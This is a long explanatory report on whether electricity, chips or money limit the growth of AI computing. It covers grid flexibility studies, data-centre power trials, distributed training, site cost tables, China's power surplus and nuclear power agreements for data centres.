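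The 99% reliability target suits solar as well. Going from 90% to 99% gives the owner 10% more computing time, worth about 20 cents per kWh, and in nearly every climate the extra panels and batteries cost less than that. Going from 99% to 99.9% costs more than the extra computing is worth everywhere. So the result applies to training, but a company that sells a service around the clock would need backup power or a grid connection.

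### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid by putting data centres in space, where solar panels in the right orbit get almost constant sunlight and need little storage. SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose. Tests so far have been far smaller. A startup called Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 in November 2025 and ran small AI models on it, and Google announced plans that month for two prototype satellites by early 2027. Google's researchers estimated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram, perhaps by the mid-2030s, before launching a data centre cost about as much as powering one on Earth. Cooling is also harder, because heat can leave only as radiation in a vacuum. A flat panel at 27°C that radiates from both sides gets rid of roughly 0.8 kW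 per square metre, so a 1 GW data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiators as well as its solar panels. Starcloud's test shows that the electronics can survive for a while in orbit, but it provides very little evidence about the cost of a gigawatt, and none of these plans will relieve a power shortage in the next few years.

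## Can data centres fit their demand to the power available?

Data centre operators can use less power when the grid is short of it, instead of finding more. Shortages usually last a few hours and affect some places more than others, so an operator can cut its load in those hours or move work to another time or place. It can also spread one training run over several sites so that none of them needs a huge connection.

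### How 76 GW could fit on the existing grid

In the earlier example, the area can supply at most 1,400 MW, and a new 200 MW data centre would push demand above that limit for 100 hours a year. If the data centre cut its load by an average of 50 MW in those hours, it would give up 5,000 MWh, or 0.29% of the 1.75 million MWh it could use in a year. The utility could then connect it without first building a new line.

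Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a study from Duke University, did a similar calculation for 22 regional grids that serve 95% of American peak demand:

1. They collected hourly demand for 2016 to 2024 and took each grid's highest summer and winter demand as the most it could serve in those seasons.
2. They added the same new load to every hour.
3. They counted any energy above the seasonal limit as energy the new load would have to give up.
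4. They divided that by what the new load would use in a year at full power, and averaged the result over the nine years.
5. They adjusted the size of the new load until the average came to a chosen share, such as 0.25%.

At 0.25%, the 22 grids could take 76 GW, about 10% of the country's peak demand. Berkeley Lab's reference case has American data centres adding about 47 GW of average power between 2025 and 2030, so 76 GW would be a lot of room. Accepting more cuts makes room for more load:

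| Energy given up | New load | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The 0.25% is a share of energy, equivalent to switching off all of the new load for about 22 hours a year. Most of the cuts are partial, so they are spread over 85 hours and average about a quarter of the new load. In about 12 of those hours, the new load would have to drop by more than half. At 1.7 hours each, there would be roughly 50 cuts a year.

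### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation's biggest omission is the limited capacity of power lines. It treats each region as if electricity could flow freely within it, so a new load could stay below the regional limit and still overload the line that serves it. Norris and colleagues say their results are therefore not an accurate estimate of how much load the system can add.

Even at the regional level, the spare capacity isn't always where developers want to build. PJM's share of the 76 GW is 13.3 GW. That share would rise to only 23.6 GW if data centres gave up 1% of their energy, short of the 30 GW that PJM expected them to add to its peak demand by 2030.

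The study also leaves out how quickly power plants can start up and change their output. It assumes that spare capacity is lowest when demand is highest, which becomes less true as solar power grows, because spare capacity can be lowest after sunset. Its averages, such as the typical cut of 1.7 hours, don't show the worst cases, and a data centre's contract would have to cover even the longest cut in the hottest summer.

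The study's estimate of the room for new load would be higher if it counted the power plants that grids keep beyond what they needed for their highest past demand. But operators hold that reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, so data centres couldn't safely use all of it. Every new factory, heat pump or inflexible data centre since 2024 has also reduced the room for new load.

### Moving work to another hour or another site

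Data centres can delay some computing, such as training runs and the processing of large batches of documents that nobody needs right away. Chatbot users need their answers immediately, but a data centre in another region can often produce them.

*Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, University of Edinburgh, November 2026) estimated how much extra load a network can carry when data centres delay work or send it to another site. The study placed three data centres on a standard test network with 118 connection points and 186 lines, then calculated the largest total load the network could carry in every hour of a year without overloading a line. The data centres could delay 20% of their work by up to six hours and send another 40% to a different site within the same hour. The remaining 40% had to run where and when it arrived.

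| What the data centres could do | Largest load | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4,635 MW | |
| Move work to another site | 4,884 MW | 5% |
| Delay work | 5,620 MW | 21% |
| Both | 6,232 MW | 34% |

Delaying work helped more than moving it to another site. Delayed work could use spare capacity on the power lines at any time in the next six hours, but moving work helped only if the other site had spare capacity at that moment. Using both methods together gained 362 MW more than the sum of the gains from using each alone.

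Unlike the Duke study, this one models the power lines, and it still finds a large benefit. But the network isn't real, and the model plans the whole year with every hour's demand, sunshine and wind known in advance, whereas a real operator has to forecast them. Part of the gain also comes from running some lines close to their limits for more of the year, which leaves less spare capacity for unexpected events.

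### Trials on real hardware

Emerald AI, which makes software for controlling data centres' power use, has led several trials with Nvidia, Oracle, EPRI and utilities. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Phoenix, and *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes the others.

| Trial | Size | Cut | Effect on the work |
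| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 processors | 25% for 3 hours, on two days | Flexible jobs slowed or paused within agreed limits; real-time jobs untouched |
| London | 96 processors, 130 kW | 10–40% for 2 to 10 hours | Top-priority jobs ran at almost full speed; others waited |
| Virginia | 80 processors, 60 kW | Each chip limited to 375 watts for 3 hours | Answers began about 0.03 seconds later; a site in Chicago took about 10% of the requests |

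In Phoenix, the team sorted the jobs by how much slowing their users would accept, from none to 50%. The software then limited the power of some chips, paused some jobs and gave others fewer processors. It met its power target in all 33 experiments without slowing any job beyond its agreed limit. The London cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds of an unannounced request.

These results show that the controls work on small clusters running many separate jobs. The London cluster drew less than a thousandth of the power of Meta's 150 MW site, and the teams chose test jobs to resemble commercial ones. A giant training run would be harder to manage because its chips work in step. The operator can't pause only part of the run, so it has to slow the whole run or save its progress and stop.

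Colangelo and colleagues write that cutting data centres' demand by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW. That is close to Duke's 98 GW, but in Duke's calculation 71 of the 177 hours need a cut deeper than 25%, so fewer data centres would fit if they never cut more than that.

Some full-size data centres have cut their power use too. Norris and colleagues report that Google has postponed non-urgent work during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the American Southeast, Europe and Taiwan, though they don't give the size of the cuts.

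### Why owners resist, and what might persuade them

Grid operators have long paid customers to use less electricity in an emergency, which is called demand response. Few data centres take part. Pausing an H100 for an hour saves about 8 cents of electricity (1.3 kWh at 6 cents per kWh) but loses computing worth $2.40 at the rental price used earlier. Grid operators would have to pay a very high rate to make up the difference.

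Bitcoin miners earn much less from each kilowatt-hour than other data centres do, and they are more willing to cut their demand. One mining company in Texas made more in a month from demand response than from mining, and at times cut its load by 95%.

Data centre owners have other reasons to refuse to cut their power use. They often promise customers uninterrupted service and pay penalties if they fail to provide it. In a building with many tenants, somebody also has to decide whose machines slow down and who gets the payment for using less power.

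Cutting power use is much more worthwhile if it gets a data centre connected to the grid earlier. A 200 MW site could run about 150,000 H100s, which would provide computing worth about $3.2 billion a year at the same rental price. Giving up 0.25% of that computing would cost $8 million a year, while connecting a year sooner would bring in $3.2 billion. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, it would pay for 40 years of cuts.

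Under a flexible connection, a customer gets power sooner but accepts cuts when the grid is short of power. ERCOT began studying some large users on these terms in 2022, and the Californian utility PG&E has a similar programme called Flex Connect. Muthiah and Parmar (2026), both of the consultancy ICF, write in *How load flexibility buys time for America’s data center boom* that where power is scarce, new customers increasingly have to either bring their own supply or be flexible. Harder (2026) reports in *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* that Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia formed an alliance in September 2026 to promote flexible data centres.

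Utilities have less to gain from fast connections than cloud companies do. American regulators allowed utilities an average return on equity of 9.7% in 2025, while Amazon's cloud business had an operating margin of 39.5% early that year, according to *From Barrier to Bridge*. The two percentages measure different things, but they help explain why a cloud company will take risks that a utility won't. If a data centre fails to cut its load when it promised to, the utility may have to black out other customers. Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, reported in June that utilities and data centres were still looking for common operating guidelines. A flexible connection also needs its own transformers, so it can't shorten the wait for them.

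Google pays other customers to shift their electricity use so that it can keep its own chips running. Its head of data centre energy says this is often faster and cheaper than making its own sites flexible, according to Lutz (2026), in *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM*. A virtual power plant is a group of customers whose combined cuts in electricity use replace the output of a power station. Howland (2026) reports in *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW* that the deal had grown from 100 MW to more than 1 GW by October. These cuts can relieve a regional shortage, but they relieve an overloaded local line only if the customers are on the side it supplies.

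### Letting batteries take the cut

A data centre can draw less from the grid and keep its chips running if it gets the rest of its power from another source. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance to Advance Flexible AI Data Centers*, lists batteries and on-site generators as options, alongside moving computing work. Many sites already have backup generators, but pollution rules often limit their use. A battery can discharge during peak demand and recharge overnight.

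Batteries are well suited to the short cuts in the Duke study. For a 200 MW site, covering a typical cut of a quarter of the load for 1.7 hours takes about 90 MWh of storage. Replacing the whole load for two hours takes 400 MWh, which would cost $120 million at an assumed $300 per kWh. That is small compared with the cost of a year's delay, but 15 times the $8 million a year that the site would lose by slowing down instead. So a battery makes most sense for a service that can't slow down, or where it has a second use, such as smoothing the load swings from training. Long cuts are more expensive to cover. A 40% cut for ten hours, the upper end of what the London trial tested, would take 800 MWh.

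### Training one model at 23 sites

A company that can't get 10 GW in one place might get a few hundred megawatts in each of many places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) works out how to train a single model across sites like these. The design puts data centres beside 23 gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connects them with a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre.

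Each site keeps a full copy of the model and uses its share of a batch of data to calculate how the model's internal numbers, or parameters, should change. The sites then combine their results over the network and update their copies before starting the next batch. They have to wait for this exchange, so it matters how long it takes.

Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained for 100 days on 2,000 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Training it would take about 100 times as much computing as training Grok 4 did.

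| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of updates | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Computing time for each update | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Time for signals to travel round the ring | 4,800 km × 5 millionths of a second per km | 0.02 seconds |
| Time to send the data | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ÷ 6 million billion bits per second | 0.19 seconds |

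The exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of the computing time, so the run would last at most five days longer. The sites could reduce this delay by sending some results while still calculating others.

Distance is a minor problem, and most of the time is spent sending the data. Each link needs 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, including $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips $150 billion. The design depends on dedicated fibre. A typical home internet connection uploads about 60 million bits per second, a hundred-millionth of the speed of one of these links, and Epoch AI considers it unlikely that projects training over the public internet will gather as much computing as the leading companies this decade.

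Companies have already tried parts of this. Nvidia has trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two sites 1,000 km apart, and Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI.

The power supply is the weaker part of the design. Many of the chosen plants have spare capacity because the grid needs them only at peak times. The largest, in Maryland, produces 2% of what it could in a year. If a data centre used that plant's power all year, the grid would lose it at peak times unless the data centre cut its load then. The design could handle a cut at one site, because the others could take a larger share of each batch. A heatwave across the whole East would affect many of the sites at once and slow the run. Splitting the run also doesn't reduce the total need for power plants and transformers.

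Epoch AI admits that these particular plants are unlikely to supply so much power, and it expects companies to avoid this arrangement if they can. A training run spread over many sites has more links that can fail and needs permits from many authorities. Future training methods might also require more communication than long-distance links can carry. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to build larger single sites first, and to combine sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each once they need more than about 10 GW. The developer Crusoe already says that its single 1.8 GW site in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW.

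## Does power limit AI computing more than chips or money do?

Extra power adds computing only if there are chips to use it. The binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits growth, so that more of any other input would not help. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) calculates the power that does any computing as min(PA, PC), the smaller of the power available (PA) and the power the chips could use (PC). If a country has 10 GW of power for AI but its chips need only 6 GW, another power plant adds no computing without more chips. Money pays for both power and chips, so a shortage of it would limit both.

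If power is scarcer than chips, finished chips should be sitting idle for lack of electricity, buyers should be paying rising prices for sites that already have power, and computing should be growing more slowly where power is scarce.

### Idle chips and expensive sites

Many people in and around the industry say that power is the limit. CSIS starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, in Works in Progress, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects a lack of power to hold back all future data centres. It also quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who said his company would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who told Congress that energy will limit how abundant AI becomes. According to *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*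 (Mills, 2026), Goldman Sachs considers power the biggest risk to trillions of dollars of planned spending.

All of them would gain if governments and utilities treated power supply as urgent. Huang sells the chips that need the power, Zuckerberg and Altman want grid connections and permits, and Goldman arranges finance for digital infrastructure. They may still be right, but a stock of chips sitting idle for lack of power would be better evidence than their statements.

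The best-known report of power limiting AI computing comes from Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a late 2025 podcast interview that the company could end up with chips it couldn't plug in, and that this was already his problem. He said he was short of "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power, so slow construction may have been part of the problem.

Outsiders can't count idle chips directly. Epoch AI tracks 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, and it hasn't matched the rest to any building. But a very large stockpile would be hard to hide. Of the American capacity planned for 2026, roughly 6 GW reportedly faced delay or cancellation. If the chips for all 6 GW had arrived on time, two to three million processors would be idle. Nvidia had sold only 3.4 million of its GB200 and GB300 processors by the end of 2025, according to Epoch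 AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

Companies with that many idle chips would have little reason to order more, except to keep their place in the queue. Yet TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion that year, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Some chips are probably waiting for power, but there is little sign that most of the industry's chips are.

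Some developers pay a premium for power by building on-site gas plants. The IEA estimates that this power costs 18 to 22 cents per kWh, about three times what large users can pay for grid power in Texas. Companies that already have grid connections have also found new customers. Anthropic is getting computing from five new sites, and the sponsors of three of them (TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8) started out as bitcoin miners. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) includes a large power connection and completed interconnection work in what distinguishes such sites from an empty field.

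So powered sites are scarce, but that doesn't make them scarcer than chips. TSMC's customers can't get everything they want either.

Limited power seems to have changed where companies build data centres more than how much they build. Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, has had waits of up to seven years for power, but the three largest operating AI sites are in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas. Nobody knows how much more companies would have built with unlimited power.

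Goldman's own count of troubled projects points to local opposition more than a lack of power. Mills reports that developers had cancelled or significantly delayed 86 projects since January 2026, and that local opposition was directly linked to 76 of them. A lack of power could therefore be the whole explanation for at most ten. But the count probably misses projects that are waiting in a grid queue, and some of the opposition is about electricity bills.

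### How fast chips and sites have grown

The combined computing power of each quarter's new chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. In 2023, buyers were rushing to get Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia has started shipping its new Rubin chips, but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July quarter.

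The table compares this with other growth rates from Epoch AI. The site figures are for the record holder at each date, and the inference figure assumes a fixed model on Nvidia's recent chips.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
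| IT power of the largest site | 10 months | 2.3-fold |
| Inference capacity | 7 months | 3.4-fold |
| Tokens that AI companies process | Under 4 months | About 10-fold |

Computing at the largest site has grown about 1.4 times as fast as its power, which matches the 40% yearly gain in the energy efficiency of AI hardware.

The power that each quarter's new chips need has been growing about 1.8-fold a year, more slowly than the power of the largest site. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's site in Abilene had 0.3 GW running in April 2026 and about 0.8 GW by November. Such growth is hard to reconcile with a power shortage holding back the whole industry. However, the largest sites belong to developers who succeeded in getting power, so they are weak evidence about everyone else.

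Chip supply also grows in jumps. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. No grid can double its supply in three months. Power could therefore be sufficient between chip generations and fall short when the next one ships.

Computing may already be scarce. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 processors at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens of text per second if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. The rate depends on how much text the model has to read first. Demand was perhaps 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second and was growing about three times as fast as capacity. These ranges are too wide to tell whether a shortage has already begun or is still some time away.

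A lack of power, a lack of chips or slow memory could each cause such a shortage. To produce the next token, a rack of 72 GB200 processors has to read all 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6's weights. At 576 terabytes per second, this takes 0.87 milliseconds, even for a single user. Many users can share each read, but extra electricity doesn't make the memory faster.

### The case that America can get the power

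The best-known argument against a power bottleneck is *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, which Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI published in December 2025. They argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky restated Epoch AI's reasons in July 2026:

- American electricity generation stayed flat for decades because demand did. Prices, adjusted for inflation, also stayed roughly flat from the early 2000s, which suggests that suppliers weren't struggling to keep up.
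- Energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.
- Some sources are quick to build. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days with gas turbines, and solar power and flexible demand could add more.
- A training run can outgrow any single power plant, since the largest in the United States has a capacity of around 7 GW. Companies could then connect several sites by optical fibre.

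Ostrovsky concludes that American power supply will "probably" keep up. He admits that batteries run down after a few hours and that if flexible demand were easy, data centres would already be doing it. The xAI example also supports his conclusion less than it seems to, because the company rented turbines that were already available, and few later buyers can do the same.

Horton (2026), who worked on energy policy in the British government for eight years, argues in *AI is going to run out of power* that a shortage will come later. She uses a projection in which American AI data centres grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. At the same pace, they would need 500 GW by 2035, which she writes would take more electricity than all American customers now buy in a year. Running non-stop, they would use 4,380 TWh a year, compared with the 4,051 TWh the country used in 2025. At the 70% average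 load that EPRI assumes for AI sites, they would use about 3,070 TWh, or three-quarters of the 2025 total. Her argument doesn't contradict Epoch AI's, since supply could keep up with AI's demand until 2030 and then fail to meet another tenfold increase by 2035.

### What a 1 GW site costs to run

Recent loans make it possible to check how cheap energy is next to hardware. Consider a site with 1 GW of IT power.

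In 2026, investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years, according to Epoch AI. Most of the debt carries 5.75% interest, and the riskiest part carries 8.5%. Repaying it in five equal annual payments, at an average interest rate of 6%, would cost $8.2 billion a year.

The developers of Anthropic's five new sites borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. At one site, Lake Mariner, the interest rate is 7.75% and the lease could run for 20 years with extensions. On those terms, the buildings for 1 GW cost $1.1 billion a year.

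With a PUE of 1.2, the site draws 1.2 GW and uses 10.5 TWh a year at full load. The table shows the yearly cost at three electricity prices: the low end of what large users pay in Texas and Louisiana, twice that, and a typical price for on-site gas power.

| Price per kWh | Electricity | Chips | Buildings | Total | Electricity's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 cents | $0.6 billion | $8.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $9.9 billion | 6% |
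| 12 cents | $1.3 billion | $8.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $10.5 billion | 12% |
| 20 cents | $2.1 billion | $8.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $11.4 billion | 19% |

Doubling the electricity price raises the total cost by only 6%. The result depends most on how long the chips last. If the owner could spread their cost over eight years instead of five, electricity at 6 cents would be 9% of the total.

The loans probably don't cover the full cost, because owners often put in their own money. Huang has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information, but Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the 1.1 GW New Carlisle site at $35 billion, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. Electricity is a small share of the cost by either estimate.

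Electricity is a small share of the site's costs, but its price can still have a large effect on profit. SemiAnalysis estimates that an AI cloud earns $10–12 million per megawatt a year, which would be $10–12 billion for the site. With revenue of $11 billion and electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the site would make a profit of about $1.1 billion, and doubling the electricity price would take more than half of that. A company that rents out computing can therefore pay only so much for power, though one racing to release a better model may be willing to pay more.

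### Why money can't always buy power in time

The sum shows that buyers can afford expensive power, but paying more can't speed up everything a new supply depends on. Suppose factories can deliver 20 GW of gas turbines next year and developers want 30 GW. Developers bid up the price until some of them give up, and the rest share the same 20 GW. The bidding determines which data centres open on time, but it doesn't increase the number that do.

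High prices bring in some power quickly. Developers can buy engines, fuel cells or solar panels, or pay other customers to use less at peak times. But the IEA expects on-site gas to cover only a small part of the growth by 2030, so most new sites will still depend on the grid. High prices also encourage turbine and transformer makers to expand, which should relieve the shortage over several years. Until then, a lack of power can delay a project even if its owner would pay twice the price.

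So Ostrovsky's cost argument is more convincing for 2030 than for 2027. It also depends on suppliers believing that the demand will last, and equipment makers have reasons to be cautious about expanding.

### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

Epoch AI used to be more worried about power. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) looked at four possible limits on training runs: power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency (the delays as signals travel between chips). For each, they estimated supply conservatively and worked out the largest run it would allow. They assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that a single company could get only 10% to 40% of the power and chips available for AI.

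*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would probably be feasible by 2030. It considered power likely to be the first limit reached, followed by the capacity to make chips. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* summarises a later Epoch AI analysis, which found that companies could probably get the chips and capital for giant AI supercomputers but might run short of power.

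Developers were already planning sites of 1 to 5 GW when the 2024 analysis came out, and New Carlisle has since passed 1 GW. But no company has come close to testing the analysis's main conclusion. The largest known training run, for Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, according to Epoch AI. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be 400 times as large, and runs would have to grow nearly threefold every year from mid-2025 to reach that size by the end of 2030. If companies choose smaller runs, that won't disprove the analysis, which was about what would be possible, but it will make the power needs of a 2 × 10²⁹ run less relevant.

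### China has the power and America has the chips

China is the best test of what happens when power is plentiful. It connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, ten times as much as the United States, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. About 83% of the increase was wind and solar, so the gap in firm power is smaller. But China still added 54 GW of coal and gas plants, more than the roughly 43 GW the United States added from all sources. *Power Divide*, a newsletter post, puts China's 2025 additions even higher, at 543 GW.

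Rui Ma, who toured China's AI centres in 2025, wrote that people there consider energy a "solved problem" (Roytburg, 2025, *AI experts return from China stunned*).

China still has far less AI computing than the United States. As of May 2025, the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

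American and allied export controls restrict China's access to the best chips and the tools for making them. Hazy Research cites public American estimates that Huawei made a few hundred thousand advanced AI chips in 2025. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. China's surplus of power partly makes up for less efficient chips, because the country can use more electricity for the same work, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of chips.

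In the formula, then, PC is the smaller number in China. Hazy Research concludes that America is instead short of energy. The comparison doesn't prove this, because a country can have far more chips than China and still be short of them.

Chips are also much easier to move than power plants. If American sites were full and chips were plentiful, buyers would have reason to send more chips to countries with spare power, and the American share of AI computing would fall. The three-quarters figure is too old to show whether this has started.

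### Money after the market falls

In August 2026, Epoch AI argued that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading AI companies, using Anthropic as a test. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Less than a year later, lenders had provided or committed nearly $50 billion in debt for its chips and buildings.

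A separate company borrows from investors to buy racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, whose lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the racks, and Broadcom has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at a higher interest rate of 8.5%.

The protection would be weakest if demand for AI collapsed, which is when lenders would most need it. Anthropic might miss payments just as the resale value of its racks fell and Broadcom's own business suffered.

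An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Epoch AI's argument depends on that growth continuing, so it is weaker than it was in August, though 47% in three months is still very fast.

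Lower share prices don't cancel loans that investors have already committed. Investors will pay out Anthropic's TPU debt in about 16 stages, including around $24 billion by summer 2027, so if lenders became more cautious, it would mostly affect later projects. The largest technology companies also pay for most of their building themselves. Shortly before the worst of the share price falls, Mills reported that Goldman expected debt to cover about 35% of these companies' capital spending in 2027. But they account for only 40% of the credit raised for AI. Smaller cloud companies, developers and AI laboratories have less cash and would probably have to cut back first.

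For a 1 GW site, the cost of borrowing matters more than the price of electricity. Raising the interest rate on financing for the chips from 6% to 10% would add $0.9 billion to the yearly cost, while doubling the electricity price from 6 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour would add $0.6 billion.

Further ahead, money looks like a harder limit than power. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of the country's GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Going from 50 to 500 GW in Horton's example would cost about $20 trillion at $45 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, that is $4 trillion a year, six times present spending and about 12% of GDP. Investors would probably balk at spending that much well before AI used three-quarters of the country's electricity.

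The leading laboratories can grow faster than the industry for a while, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their computing grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from 25% to 100% in about three years. After that they could grow only as fast as total production. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up total production would require dramatic economic changes.

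### Better models from the same power

Better AI models don't always need proportionally more electricity, according to evidence Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, so a limit on power may not limit AI's abilities to the same degree. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get better results from the same number of calculations, has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years.

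Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took under 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than a fifth of what Grok 4 took the year before. Training Grok 4 used 0.31 TWh, so at the same efficiency a run of 10²⁶ calculations would use about 0.06 TWh. Over 100 days, that is an average of 26 MW, less than the output of one 30 MW gas turbine.

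McCandlish's figure covers only released models. Anthropic also has three unreleased models. The one from November scores well above the company's best public model and may have needed much more computing.

Suppose a company has a fixed 100 MW for training. Each year its researchers halve the number of calculations needed for a given result, and it replaces its chips with ones that do 1.4 times as many calculations per watt. After one year, 100 MW does work that would have taken 280 MW at the start, and after three years, about 2,200 MW. The halving is only an assumption, and new chips would still cost money, but the company could keep improving its models without a larger grid connection.

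Running models is getting more efficient too. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But demand has been growing even faster, so a power shortage could raise prices or restrict use while the best models kept improving.

Research also needs power, because companies find better algorithms by running experiments. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a long enough power shortage would slow algorithmic progress too.

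## How much nuclear power can data centres get, and when?

Technology companies have signed agreements covering about 17.5 GW of American nuclear power, enough to run roughly a dozen sites the size of New Carlisle. Almost half is electricity that existing reactors already produce and sell to other customers. More than a third would come from new reactors, mostly of types that nobody has yet run commercially in the United States. The remaining 3 GW would come from upgrading old plants and reopening closed ones, and is the only part likely to add much supply before the early 2030s.

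### Which agreements add electricity

Suppose a 1 GW reactor supplies a city, and a data centre signs a contract for all its output. The city still needs 1 GW, so other power plants have to generate more or somebody has to build new ones. The data centre can say it runs on nuclear power, but the grid has 1 GW more demand and no more supply.

The contract does help if the reactor would otherwise have closed. Meta's deal for the Clinton plant in Illinois is an example. The plant was heading for closure in 2027 for financial reasons, according to *Beyond the Hype*, a study of nuclear deals for the Carnegie Endowment (Pendleton and Schuessler, 2026). Meta's 20-year agreement covers 1,121 MW and starts in June 2027, after a state subsidy ends. Constellation, which owns the plant, says it will also expand output by 30 MW. Meta is buying the plant's clean energy credits, and the electricity will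 still go to the regional market.

Uprates, restarts and new reactors add to the electricity supply. An uprate increases the output of a running reactor, usually with better turbines, steam generators and controls. A life extension lets a reactor run beyond its current licence, so paying for one adds no supply until that licence expires.

In June 2026, Pendleton and Schuessler counted agreements for up to 13 GW. About 6.9 GW was in power purchase agreements (PPAs) and 6.1 GW in direct partnerships with companies developing new reactors. The table sorts these deals by type of purchase. It also adds later deals, and a reactor restart that their list of PPAs omits.

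| What the agreements buy | June 2026 | Updated | Does it add supply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing output, with or without life extensions | 5.2 GW | 7.9 GW | Only if the plant would have closed |
| Uprates | 0.4 GW | 1.6 GW | Yes, mostly from 2028 |
| Restarts | 0.8 GW | 1.4 GW | Yes, from 2027 |
| New reactors | 6.6 GW | 6.6 GW | Yes, if developers build them |

The figure for new reactors includes 500 MW from Google's programme with the reactor company Kairos Power. The first PPA under that programme covers 50 MW, but the study's PPA total is hard to reach without counting all 500 MW. Another 1.8 GW comes from Google's agreement with Elementl, a developer that is preparing three sites but hasn't yet chosen a reactor.

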